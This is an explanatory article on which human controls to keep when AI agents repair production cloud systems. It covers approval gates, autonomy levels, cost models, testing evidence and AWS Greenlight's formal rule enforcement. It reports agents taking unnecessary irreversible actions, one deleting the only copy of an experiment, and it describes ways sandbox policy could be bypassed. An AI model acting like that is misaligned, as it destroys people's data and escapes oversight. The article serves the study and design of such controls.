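# When AI-executed fixes in production cloud systems need manual controls

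## Cloud incidents, fixes and manual controls

Online shops, banks and most other large internet services run on cloud systems, in which many computers in data centres share the work and engineers control them through software. Engineers call the live system that serves real users *production*, as distinct from the copies they use for testing. An *incident* is when production breaks or slows down enough to hurt users, and *remediation* is any change to production meant to end or repair the fault. Until recently, a person either made each of these changes or wrote the script that made it. Part of the work is now done by AI agents, which are language models that choose and call software tools in a loop to reach a goal. Some agents only diagnose faults, while others also repair them, sometimes without waiting for a person's approval.

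Companies that use AI agents to fix production cloud systems have to decide which manual controls to keep for each kind of fix, and what evidence would justify dropping one. Manual controls are the ways a person can inspect, approve, stop, reverse or carry out a change without the agent. The answers are unlikely to be the same for every fix, because a wrong fix can interrupt service for a few seconds or destroy a year of customer records.

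### From alert to repair

An incident usually begins when monitoring software, which tracks measurements such as error rates and response times, detects that one of them has crossed a limit and sends an alert (a "page") to an engineer's phone. The engineer is on call, which means she must be reachable during her shift and able to work on production within minutes. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter on how the company's site reliability engineers keep its services running, gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that face users and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. The shorter time is needed because a service that promises to be up 99.99% of the time may be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter, and a five-minute response uses more than a third of that before the engineer starts work. Many teams also keep a second engineer on call, who may pick up pages that the first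 one misses.

Diagnosis comes next, though engineers often diagnose only enough to choose a fix. In *Generic mitigations*, Mace (2020) separates mitigation, any action that reduces the impact of a breakage, from the final repair, and argues that teams should judge themselves by time to mitigate rather than time to fix. She recommends that every service have a few generic mitigations ready, such as restoring the previous software version or moving traffic to another data centre. These work against many faults, and an engineer can use them before fully understanding the outage. The engineer still has to know roughly what kind of fault it is. If a new release is causing the errors, for example, moving traffic away from the machines that already have it helps only until the release reaches more machines.

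*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) walks through the remaining steps, execution and checking, in a simulated incident. An agent built on Google's Gemini model proposed a restart, the engineer read the plan and approved it, and the restart failed. The agent then found that this was the only failing job in its group of machines, which suggested that the fault was in the job's own program or settings. After the engineer directed it to the source code, the agent took under two minutes to find the error in a recent configuration change, then wrote a patch for him to review. The agent and the engineer had both got the first fix wrong, but the mistake had little consequence because the failure was immediately visible and the restart did no further damage.

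Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, follows much the same sequence. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes how an alarm triggers a notification that starts AWS's DevOps Agent, which reads logs, firewall rules and recent changes, then presents a mitigation plan for review.

Some incidents have no ready-made fix. Google's *Incident Response* describes an outage in which customers in Europe could not create new clusters, the groups of machines that run their software, for 6 hours and 40 minutes. The on-call engineer got the page at 6:41 a.m., but the team did not have a plausible cause, a corrupted software image, until 9:56. One attempted repair needed an hour-long rebuild, which the team had to restart when it was 90% done because a second location relied on the same bad source. Waiting a few minutes for someone's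 approval would have made little difference. Speed is a better argument for letting an agent act alone in short incidents with well-known fixes, where those minutes are a large share of the outage.

Larger incidents also need a rule about who may change the system. In the fictional outage that opens Google's *Managing Incidents*, the on-call engineer rolls back a release, which doesn't help. A colleague she has not spoken to then deploys a small improvement that takes down the remaining servers. The chapter recommends having an incident commander who assigns the work and letting only the operations team modify the system. An agent that can change production needs to follow the same rule, or it will add to the changes that nobody else knows about.

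### Four fixes in one online shop

For example, an online shop sells household goods. Customers reach it through web processes, which are running programs. These are *stateless*, meaning they keep nothing of value between requests. A database stores accounts and orders. Developers publish a new version of the shop's software, called a release, several times a week. Every night, a billing program calculates what each customer owes after discounts and refunds, then sends the amounts to a card processor and to the company's accounts.

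An engineer or an agent might restart a web process that has stopped responding, or roll back a bad release to the previous version. If the database environment (the database and its servers and settings) is badly misconfigured, deleting it and recreating it from a template may look quicker than finding the error. If the billing program crashed halfway or used the wrong prices, somebody has to rerun the calculation.

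These fixes differ in *blast radius*, the set of systems, users or records that an action can harm if it is wrong. They also differ in whether they are *reversible*. An action is reversible only if people can fully undo its effects, including those outside the system, in acceptable time. The ratings below are judgements about a typical shop, and a real shop would have to make its own ratings.

| Fix | Blast radius | Reversibility | Urgency | When an error shows |
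|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a stateless process | One process and the requests it was handling | Nothing lasting to undo | Minutes | Within minutes |
| Roll back a release | Every customer of the shop | Usually, by releasing the newer version again | Minutes | Minutes for a crash, much longer for a lost security patch |
| Delete and recreate the database environment | All accounts and orders, and every service that reads them | Only as far back as the last backup that works | Varies; often a slower repair exists | At once if the database is empty, days if a few records are missing |
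| Rerun the billing calculation | Every customer in that night's run, and the accounts | Records yes; payments only through refunds and corrections | Hours, before the amounts go out | Days or weeks, perhaps through a complaint |

The restart is the mildest of the four, but it has drawbacks. *Debug production safely*, an online tutorial, points out that a restart clears the memory that might have explained the fault, and that restarting every service at once can bring down a healthy database when the services all reconnect. The second drawback matters more for an agent, which can issue fifty restarts as easily as one.

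Rollbacks are not always safe. In *AI in SRE*, Google's paper on AI in its own operations, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues warn that when developers submit dozens of changes in quick succession, returning to the last good version may also remove bug fixes and security patches added since then. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas add that a normally safe rollback may be unsafe while the service is receiving new configuration. In Mace's experience, far too many teams believe they can roll back safely until they discover during an outage that they can't. She is just as sceptical of backups that nobody has practised restoring, and the database fix can be reversed only by restoring such a backup.

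The billing rerun charges some customers twice, but monitoring would not normally detect this because the web pages still load and the database still responds. Restoring last night's database does not refund payments the card processor has already taken.

The risk of a fix also depends on when it is carried out. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, which means taking a group of machines out of service by sending its traffic elsewhere. This may be low-risk on an ordinary afternoon, but at a regional traffic peak the other machines may not be able to handle the extra load. A company that permanently classifies each fix as safe or dangerous will therefore misclassify some.

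A *dry run*, which simulates an action and reports what it would change, helps with part of this. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require one from any system that Google intends for agents, so that the agent, the safety software and human reviewers can predict the outcome and the blast radius. In the shop, a dry run of the deletion would list the databases it would delete, and an engineer might spot the wrong name. A dry run of the billing job could show the new totals beside the old ones before any money moved. Dry runs are less useful for a restart, and they cannot reveal every effect. Mace argues that teams cannot know a mitigation's knock-on effects in a complex system until they have used it for real, so she wants them to exercise it regularly.

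### Scripts and agents

Automatic repair is much older than language models. The shop could have a script to restart any web process that fails three health checks. The script follows the same steps each time, so an engineer can read them all before switching it on, and by approving the script she in effect approves every future restart.

Unlike a script, an agent chooses its steps during the incident, so nobody can read them in advance. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, calls a system agentic if it keeps track of its state from step to step, selects tools or actions, and carries out plans of several steps, possibly with human approval at some of them. Malesevic and Heiser, in *AI in SRE*, a blog post that accompanies the Google paper, note that AI systems are not always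 deterministic, so the same fault may lead to a different repair next time. One of their design principles is that working automation without AI can stay as it is. The shop doesn't need an agent to restart a process after three failed checks, but it may want one for faults that no script covers.

Some agents fall between running a prewritten script and writing their own commands. The one that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe picks from a fixed set of tools, each labelled by its potential impact, such as safe, reversible or destructive. Engineers can test every tool beforehand, much as they would a script, but they cannot test in advance whether the agent will choose the right tool, target and time. A deletion tool that works correctly will still delete the wrong database if the agent names it.

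### Five kinds of manual control

inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* reports a complaint by Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, that many companies still have people watch their agents and approve their actions one by one, which limits what the technology is worth to them. Watching and approving are separate controls, though, and a company can give up one and keep the other. With an *approval gate*, the action waits until an authorised person accepts or rejects it. With monitoring, it goes ahead while a person follows it and can step in. The gate costs time on every fix, including the good ones. Monitoring costs no waiting time, but it protects the shop only if the action runs slowly enough to interrupt or is easy to undo. An engineer can halt a batch of restarts after the first few go badly. A deletion may be over before she has opened the notification.

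A "human in the loop" might be able to do at least five things. The first is to see the evidence. For a proposed change, Bilal and colleagues would give the reviewer a bundle rather than a chat transcript: the exact change, the conditions it relies on, the checks it has passed, the plan for a gradual rollout, the steps for undoing it, and links to the underlying data. Approval means little without something like this, because an engineer who sees only "restart recommended" has no basis for agreeing or refusing.

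Approval comes second. For the billing run, it may do more than catch errors, because some rules on financial changes forbid whoever makes a change from approving it.

A third control is the ability to stop an action that is under way, which must be in place before anyone needs it. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes how the company narrowly avoided a major outage when an engineer who had submitted a bad change unplugged their desktop computer before the change could spread. Google learned to identify a "big red button" before every risky action. A fourth control is the ability to reverse an action, because stopping a billing rerun at customer 40,000 does not undo the changes already made for the first 39,999.

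The last manual control is operating the system by hand, without the agent and, if necessary, without the usual tools. Google's engineers have not fully settled how much of this ability to keep. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual intervention skills artificially once AI has taken over routine mitigation, and want engineers to design the safety limits instead. Malesevic and Heiser, who also co-wrote that paper, require agents to have well-defined backups, automated or manual, and want continuity plans to cover AI failures. Manual backups depend on engineers who can still operate them, and Google's on-call chapter warns that engineers who spend long periods away from production become overconfident or underconfident and discover the gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. It recommends putting every engineer on call at least once or twice a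 quarter and running drills as well. If agents handle most of the pages, drills will have to provide more of that practice.

The approval gate can be removed without removing the other four controls. The shop could let an agent restart web processes without asking and still keep a full record of its reasons, a stop button, a way to undo its changes and an engineer who can do the restart herself. Keeping only the gate would be more dangerous, because a person would then approve deletions that she could neither examine nor undo.

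### Google's five levels of autonomy

Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade automation in incident response from L0 to L4. Their table differs slightly from their text. It labels the text's approval stage "Mitigate" and lists monitoring as automated even at L0, whereas in the text people perform all activities at that level. This section follows the text.

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
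|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | No part of the response | Investigate, approve, carry out the fix and see the incident through |
| L1, assisted | Monitors, investigates and suggests causes | Approve any action and carry it out themselves |
| L2, partial autonomy | Also carries out the fix | Approve each plan before it runs |
| L3, high autonomy | Also approves its own actions in specific, well-defined scenarios | Handle novel problems that take several steps; often receive a notification |
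| L4, full autonomy | Manages the whole incident and changes course as results come in | No step of the response; they set the limits and evaluate the agent |

At L1, the AI advises the engineer, who still runs the command herself. At L2, the AI runs the command once she approves it. Google treats L2 as either a fallback for when a safety check fails or a short stage in which people learn to trust the safeguards. L3 removes the need for approval, and the paper rightly calls for much stronger evidence before moving to L3 than before moving to L2. At L4, the AI also handles unfamiliar cases, which are still left to the engineer at L3.

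A level applies to a type of fix in a given situation, so one agent can work at several levels. Google's agent, AI Operator, waits for approval on critical operations and acts alone on minor incidents, behind a safety gateway that can pause it. The shop could likewise run restarts at L3 and keep database deletions at L1. The scale does not cover whether anyone can stop the agent, undo its work or take over by hand, so two companies could both report L3 and have very different protection.

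There is still little published evidence about agents with real authority. Bilal and colleagues searched the literature up to 28 August 2026 and found 13 operational systems with a direct evaluation. Eight of them only read data or diagnosed faults, and the other five could propose changes or carry out limited ones. None of the 13 evaluations covered the full chain from proposal through independent check and execution to rollback. Companies also run agents that they describe only in engineering reports or not at all, so practice may be ahead of the literature. But the database deletion and the billing rerun need a tested way to recover from a bad change more than any other control, while a restart hardly needs one.

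## Calculating when an agent should act without asking

Whether an approval gate is worth the wait depends on how often the agent is wrong, how much a wrong fix costs, how long the approver takes to answer and how many wrong fixes they catch. The rule below is an illustration rather than a published result, and the dollar figures are made up.

### A rule for a single fix

Suppose the shop is down and an agent has a fix ready. Let:

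- *q* be the chance that the fix is wrong
- *H* be the added harm if it is wrong, in dollars
- *r* be the share of wrong fixes that an approver would catch
- *d* be the delay from asking, in minutes
- *c* be the cost of the outage per minute

If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is *qH*. If it asks, the shop pays *cd* for the delay, and any wrong fix that the approver misses still does its harm, so the expected cost is *cd* + *q*(1 − *r*)*H*. Asking therefore prevents *qrH* of harm at a price of *cd*, and acting alone is cheaper when

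*q* < *cd* / (*rH*)

Suppose an outage costs $1,000 a minute, and an approver takes 10 minutes to answer and has a 50% chance of catching a wrong fix. Asking then costs $10,000. If a bad restart does $5,000 of harm, asking saves at most $2,500 on average, even when the restart is certain to be wrong, so the agent should restart without asking. If wrongly recreating the database environment does $5 million of harm, asking saves an average of $2.5 million per wrong fix. The agent should therefore ask if it gets at least 0.4% of these fixes wrong ($10,000 divided by $2.5 million), or one in 250.

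A worse approver makes it easier to justify acting alone. If she catches only 5% of wrong fixes, the threshold for the database rises to 4%. The database is in no less danger than before, so the sensible response is to give her better evidence or a dry run. The 50% catch rate is a guess, and only experiments on people who supervise automation can supply a real value. More precisely, *r* should be the share of harm that the approver prevents, because she may catch many minor mistakes and miss a serious one. The rule also ignores the good fixes that she wrongly refuses, which prolong the outage.

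The delay, *d*, also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can either search for missing information or ask a person who is often busy. If the person has a one in ten chance of being free in any minute, the average wait is ten minutes. The best policy in this model is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed, then ask, and sometimes to keep searching while waiting for an answer. An agent that requests approval early and checks more logs while waiting wastes less time than one that stops, so *d* should include only the minutes that asking adds.

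Such comparisons predate language models. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that earlier research on interfaces shared by people and software compared the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. The paper also sets a condition that comes before any calculation: while an agent's authorisation is unknown, it may ask for authorisation but may not change anything outside itself. The act-or-ask rule therefore applies only to fixes that the shop has already permitted the agent to make.

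If errors do not spread, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reviewing every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed one exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise reviewing nothing. This is the same as the rule above with a perfect approver (*r* = 1). When one unreviewed mistake can feed into the next, some reviews are worthwhile in the paper's model even if the expected harm per action is below the cost of a review. The model leaves 78% of actions unreviewed when that harm is about a third of the review cost, but only 8% when it is 80% of the review cost. These figures come from a conceptual model and were not estimated from data. Still, the point about spreading applies to a batch of fifty restarts, where checking the first few may expose a mistaken assumption behind all of them.

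Many teams will prefer a simpler rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has agents escalate to a person if their chance of success is below a set threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if it costs more than a set budget. Teams then don't have to estimate *H*, but a single confidence threshold works badly for fixes that would do little harm if they failed. With a threshold of 95%, an agent that is 90% sure of a restart would wait ten minutes, at a cost of $10,000, to prevent an expected $250 of harm. Asking before every irreversible action is easier to defend, because the harm from those actions is the hardest to estimate.

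### How many clean runs are enough

The threshold is useful only if the shop knows *q*. Suppose the agent has recreated database environments 750 times in tests without an error. If its true error rate were 0.4% and the runs were independent, the chance of that would be 0.996^750, or just under 5%. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that *q* is below 0.4%. More generally, *n* clean runs put the error rate below about 3/*n* at the same confidence. If one run fails, the shop needs nearly 1,200 runs in total to establish the same 0.4% limit.

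The table applies this calculation to all four fixes, with the same approver and ten-minute delay. Delaying the billing rerun costs much less because no customer is waiting for it at night, and $10 a minute roughly covers the engineer's time.

| Fix | Harm if wrong (*H*) | Cost of delay per minute (*c*) | Act alone if *q* is below | Clean independent runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a stateless process | $5,000 | $1,000 | Any value | None |
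| Roll back a release | $100,000 | $1,000 | 20% | 14 |
| Delete and recreate the database environment | $5 million | $1,000 | 0.4% | About 750 |
| Rerun the billing calculation | $500,000 | $10 | 0.04% | About 7,500 |

The agent needs the most evidence to start the billing rerun without asking, even though a mistake in it would do a tenth as much harm as a mistake with the database. Delaying the rerun does almost no harm, so even a small chance of a harmful mistake justifies asking.

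A team that recreates its database environment once a month would need more than 60 years to collect 750 runs in production. It would have to rehearse on copies instead and show that they resemble production closely enough. Even after 20 rehearsals without an error, the true error rate could be as high as 14%.

The calculation also assumes that each run is an independent draw from the incidents the agent will face. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) shows how much independence matters. The researchers tested 19 language models on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks, carried out by calling simulated web services. Every model failed on some of the same tasks. If the 19 models were independent, the true share of models able to pass such a task could still be as high as 14.6%. But many of the models come from the same developers, and the researchers counted roughly seven independent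 training pipelines, which raises the bound to 34.8%. Repeated runs were not independent either, because each model's 55 attempts at the longest chains took place in only eleven simulated worlds. Treating those attempts as independent would have made the margin of error look about half as wide as it was.

The shop could easily make the same mistake. Its 750 rehearsals might be 50 recorded incidents replayed 15 times each. If the agent does much the same thing every time it sees the same incident, the shop has closer to 50 observations than 750, and the bound is 5.8% rather than 0.4%.

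If the vendor replaces the language model behind the agent, the count of runs restarts, at least in part, because the earlier runs were done by a different agent. A change to the agent's instructions, its tools or the company's own systems can have the same effect. Faults that agents share are harder to notice. If the company's inventory lists a production database as a test copy, every agent that relies on the inventory will make the same error, and rehearsals with a correct inventory will not reveal it.

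The shop should also check how a vendor counts successes. Wan and colleagues ran each task five times. The 19 models scored between 85.4% and 92.3% when a task counted as passed if any attempt succeeded (best-of-five), but between 42.2% and 86.1% when all five attempts had to succeed. An agent can't try again after deleting the wrong database, so best-of-five results are almost no help in estimating *q*.

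### Rare, very expensive mistakes

Averages can hide the cases where approval matters most. Suppose an agent recreates 1,000 environments in a year. In 999 of them a mistake would cost $5,000, but one holds the customer database, where a mistake would cost $5 million. The average harm is about $10,000, and under the rule an agent using that figure would never ask, so it would recreate the customer database without approval. Trial runs may not correct this error, because 750 random draws from the same mix have a 47% chance of never including an environment like that one.

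The shop can avoid this by applying the rule to each target separately. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) compares an agent with a chat assistant and similarly concludes that how much more reliable the agent must be depends on the loss a failure would cause in each task. The agent is the more reliable option in that comparison, so a few tasks with very large potential losses strengthen the case for using it. In the shop, the more reliable option is the agent with a competent approver, so by the same algebra such tasks strengthen the case for asking.

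Expected cost also treats a thousand losses of $5,000 as equal to one loss of $5 million. A company that would go bankrupt from a $5 million loss should not treat them as equal, and may reasonably require approval for any value of *q*.

There is some evidence that harmful actions are rare and easy to miss. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Its safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, none of them necessary for the task. That count is uncertain, because AI judges confirmed each case and they disagreed most on this question. Three quarters of the actions were irreversible, and in 97% the agent acknowledged no risk. Some occurred in runs that the benchmark scored as solved. One agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find,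 which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. A team that estimates *q* from the share of incidents its agent resolves would record a run like that as a success.

### Do small errors compound?

So far *q* has been the chance that a whole fix is wrong, but a fix may take many steps. At AWS's re:Invent conference in December 2026, Matt Garman said that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops leaves a success rate of about 35%. ITWeb reported the remark, which introduced AWS Greenlight, a service that checks agents' actions against formal rules. The arithmetic is nearly right, since 0.999^1000 is 36.8%. Garman calculated the figure from an assumed error rate, but TecnoAndroid's headline, *Amazon Web Services, agenti IA affidabili solo nel 35% dei casi* ("AI agents reliable in only 35% of cases"), makes it sound like a measurement.

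*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) lists the assumptions behind this kind of calculation: every step has the same accuracy, errors are independent, and the agent never corrects itself, so one error ruins the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that with 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a perfect run falls below half at 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, this happens at 693 steps. If the assumptions held, modest improvements in accuracy would let agents do far longer repairs.

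In tests, agents' success rates often differ from what the formula predicts. Wan and colleagues had models attempt each task both alone and as part of a chain, so they could check the formula directly. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single tasks, which predicts about 35% success on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. Part of the gap comes from the grading, since a chain could pass without the agent redoing every intermediate task. The researchers also suggest that a model that handles the early tasks in a simulated world tends to handle the later ones, so failures cluster in a few chains.

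Dependence can also make results worse than the formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 attempts by ten models at tasks of different lengths. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33% on tasks about four times as long, but it managed only 22.2%. The paper attributes this to agents persisting in a wrong idea once they have it. That explanation fits the average over all ten models less well, since the average fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, well above the formula's prediction of roughly 34%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. According to the survey, runs are likely to go either well or catastrophically wrong, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

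Rahman and colleagues found that in software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use through a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. These numbers don't prove that one error causes the next, because agents make more errors throughout hard tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* raises this caution about observational results of this kind.

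Recovery differed far more than error rates did. The software-engineering agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages alerted them. The computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time, because they had no comparable feedback to confirm a repair. Bilal and colleagues would class this as evidence transferred from another field, because none of these agents was operating a live cloud. But the difference in feedback probably applies to live clouds too, since the shop's agent would soon see that a restart had failed, but not that a billing run was wrong.

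Garman's arithmetic therefore suits some fixes better than others. An agent might run thirty queries to diagnose a fault and then restart one process, and a badly chosen query wastes only a few seconds. But if the same agent decides 1,000 refunds separately and issues them, it cannot take back the wrong ones. If each decision has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the agent has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong. For the act-or-ask rule, the shop should estimate *q* from complete repairs of the same kind, and use multiplication only when every step must be right and nobody can undo a mistake.

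### Remediation as a constrained decision problem

The act-or-ask rule gives the agent two options and considers one fix at a time. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, July 2026) takes a broader approach, treating remediation as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a series of choices. At each point the agent observes the state of the system, picks an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and that action. The constrained version adds a second quantity, called cost, and the agent must collect as much reward as it can while keeping the expected cost under a limit.

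In their model, the agent can:

- execute one of the proposed fixes
- escalate to a person
- wait and gather more evidence
- abstain, which means deliberately doing nothing

Waiting for evidence may lower the chance of error, but the outage continues while the agent waits. Abstaining makes sense when every available fix is riskier than the fault. The agent receives a reward of 1 for resolving the incident, 0 for a partial repair or an escalation, and a penalty for a fix that fails or makes matters worse. Each fix that fails or makes matters worse counts as a *false remediation*. The operator sets a limit on the expected rate of false remediations, which was 10% in the main experiment. During training, the penalty for false remediations rises whenever the rate exceeds the limit.

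A limit on the error rate alone would count a failed restart and a lost database as one error each, so Dai and colleagues score each proposed fix on its blast radius, how hard it would be to reverse, and how uncertain its outcome is. They measure uncertainty by how much five separately trained predictors disagree about the outcome. The agent rejects a fix if any one score is too high, however promising the fix looks. In one of their examples, restarting a database and clearing a cache both have a 70% chance of success, but the restart has a blast radius of 0.70, compared with 0.10 for clearing the cache, and is much harder to undo. Finally, the agent compares the best remaining fix with the estimated benefit of escalating, which depends on how busy the on-call engineer is, how important the service is and how certain the diagnosis is.

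Dai and colleagues tested this on Train Ticket, a demonstration application made of 41 small services, running on three machines. They used the tool Chaos Mesh to inject 11 kinds of fault, such as overloaded processors, lost network packets and killed processes. Each fault hit a single service, so they knew the true cause. For each incident, they tried the available fixes in isolated copies of the system and counted a fix as successful if the measurements recovered within 60 seconds. This produced 8,320 decision records from 1,664 incidents, of which they kept 15% for the final test.

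The baselines included a runbook that prescribes a fix for each kind of fault, a language model that proposes fixes with no risk check, and several standard learning methods. The table shows five of the ten versions tested.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False remediations | Escalated to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without a risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
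| Constrained process with a single risk cost | 77.1% | 14.2% | 22.1% |
| Full method with a fixed escalation threshold | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| Full method | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The full method made 39% fewer false remediations than the runbook, but much of that may come from escalating more than a third of the cases. An escalated case cannot be a false remediation, and it counts as a success if a person resolves it. If the 11.2% false remediation rate is a share of all decisions, as the formula for the limit implies, at least 17.6% of the fixes the agent executed were wrong, which is hardly better than the runbook.

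A fairer test compared all the learning methods at about the same escalation rate, 34%, and the full method had 11.4% false remediations, against 13.8% for the best competitor. This modest improvement supports scoring the risks separately instead of adding them together.

The agent also exceeded its 10% error limit, reaching 11.2%. With a 5% limit, it reached 7.8% and escalated nearly half of its decisions. The paper calls the limit a hard requirement but acknowledges that it has no formal guarantee, since nobody can verify that past records cover the situations an agent will meet. An error rate near 10% may be fine for a restart, but the act-or-ask rule required 0.4% for the database environment.

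When the on-call engineer was busy, with a load of 0.8 on the paper's scale, the agent escalated only 2.8% of decisions. The act-or-ask rule also favors acting more often at busy times, because the engineer takes longer to answer, but the effect should be small for dangerous fixes. Doubling the delay to 20 minutes raises the database threshold only from 0.4% to 0.8%. The risk scores should still block a dangerous fix at busy times, provided they are accurate. In the paper's case study, the agent rejected a restart that could have corrupted payments in progress, because its irreversibility score of 0.59 was above the threshold of 0.55, but a slightly lower estimate would have let it through.

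The experiment used simulated faults, so it leaves several of these questions open. Real incidents often have more than one cause, and engineers may need a fix that is not among the 12 in the experiment. The agent learned from "historical" decisions made by a program that imitated a fallible operator, so the experiment cannot show how many bad fixes a tired engineer would catch. The researchers also reset the system after every trial, so no mistake was permanent. A 60-second check would pass a rollback that removed a security patch, or a billing run that charged customers twice.

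## Proving that a fix stays within limits, and undoing it when it fails

In the act-or-ask examples, a human approver adds ten minutes to the shop's outage and catches only half of the wrong fixes. Software could do part of her job by checking beforehand that a fix breaks none of the company's rules, or by undoing the fix afterwards if the system has got worse.

### How a proof about an agent works

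Automated reasoning software uses mathematical logic to work out whether a statement follows from a set of rules, facts and assumptions. It guarantees that the inference is valid but assumes the premises are true. Crouse (2025), in *Amazon's Mitigating AI Hallucinations Through This Mathematical Method*, repeats Amazon's example that if cats are mammals and mammals live on land, then cats live on land. The inference is valid, but the second premise is false, and the same reasoning would lead to the conclusion that whales live on land.

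Suppose the shop wants the rule "never delete a resource that holds the only copy of customer data". A resource is anything the agent can create or delete in the cloud, such as a server, a disk or a database. In logic, the rule is:

For every resource *r*: MayDelete(*r*) → ¬CustomerData(*r*) ∨ HasCopy(*r*)

The arrow means "only if", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The agent may delete *r* only if *r* holds no customer data or a copy of it exists elsewhere.

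An engineer then drafts the agent's permissions, which let it delete anything that has a copy or is labelled "test". A program called a solver looks for a *counterexample*, a case where the permissions allow something the rule forbids. Here that means a resource that holds customer data and has no copy, but that the agent may still delete. Only the test label could permit that deletion, so the solver reports a customer database that is labelled "test" and was never backed up.

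The engineer narrows the second permission so that it covers only test resources without customer data. A counterexample would now have to be a resource that both holds customer data and doesn't, which is impossible, so the permissions provably satisfy the rule. Three yes-or-no facts have only eight combinations, so she could have checked this case by hand. Forty facts have about a trillion, but a solver can rule out large groups of combinations at once.

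When the agent later asks to delete a database, the enforcement software only has to look up the facts about that database and allow or block the call. Amazon says an earlier product of this kind, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, checks actions in milliseconds, so the delay in the act-or-ask rule almost disappears.

A proof can also replace a lot of testing. It took 750 error-free runs to estimate that the agent's error rate was below 0.4%, whereas a proof rules out the forbidden deletion for every combination of facts in the model. But it doesn't rule out the other mistakes that the error rate includes.

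### AWS Greenlight

On 1 December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that applies automated reasoning to agents. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes how a team sets it up. Greenlight blocks every tool and network destination by default, and the team chooses which to open. A language model drafts rules from material the team selects, such as runbooks, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags rules that conflict and finds routes to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a rule change, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block.

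Users can work in plain language throughout. According to DonanımHaber's *Kontrolden çıkan yapay zeka ajanları matematikle durdurulacak* ("Runaway AI agents will be stopped with mathematics"), Greenlight produces the formal version in the background, and developers can inspect it.

Greenlight enforces the approved rules outside the agent, so the agent can't change or bypass them. For example, it does this in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that limits what a program can reach. The agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic each go through a checkpoint, where a policy engine allows or blocks them (Help Net Security, *Strands Box*, 2026). The checkpoints share a history, so a rule can depend on what the agent has already done. In AWS's demonstration, an incident-response agent may post to Slack three times in ten minutes, and its fourth post fails with an error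 that names the rule. The shop could cap restarts the same way to stop an agent from issuing fifty at once.

AWS's Matt Garman said that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule, ITWeb reports. AWS went further in its announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*, saying that agents "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks". Garman's claim is roughly right for rules already written formally, if the enforcement software has no bugs. The announcement's claim doesn't follow from his, because an agent can obey every rule and still do great harm.

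A solver can prove that a policy holds in every scenario in its model because it considers all of them. The team has to repeat the proof whenever someone adds a tool or changes a permission. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, also reports the claim that companies need to test each rule only once because a policy that holds in one scenario will hold in all of them. But testing one scenario doesn't prove that the policy holds in the others.

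Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, was more careful in an interview with the Czech magazine Computertrends, saying that a proof holds only for the rules and the system that the customer has specified and modelled (*AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, "AWS Greenlight builds mathematical barriers around AI agents"). He called Greenlight one tool in a set. He also declined to estimate how long a company would need to turn its policies into rules, because legal, finance and other teams have requirements that may contradict each other. People have to resolve any contradictions that Greenlight reveals.

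Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Greenlight in its first days. The closest outside assessment is a comment about AWS's agent controls in general, in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I.* (2026). Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the magazine that customers who get their infrastructure, agent software and security controls from one provider still need ways to test whether the controls work.

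One reason to test is that the sandbox contains a lot of complex code that has to be trustworthy and "bugs could mean bypassed policy", as Marc Brooker acknowledges in AWS's post on the design of Strands Box. Only the operating system guards files that a team lets the agent access directly, so the policy engine neither checks nor records what the agent does with them. If the shop's only copy of an export file is one of these files, the rule about customer data does not protect it.

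### How a permitted fix can still be wrong

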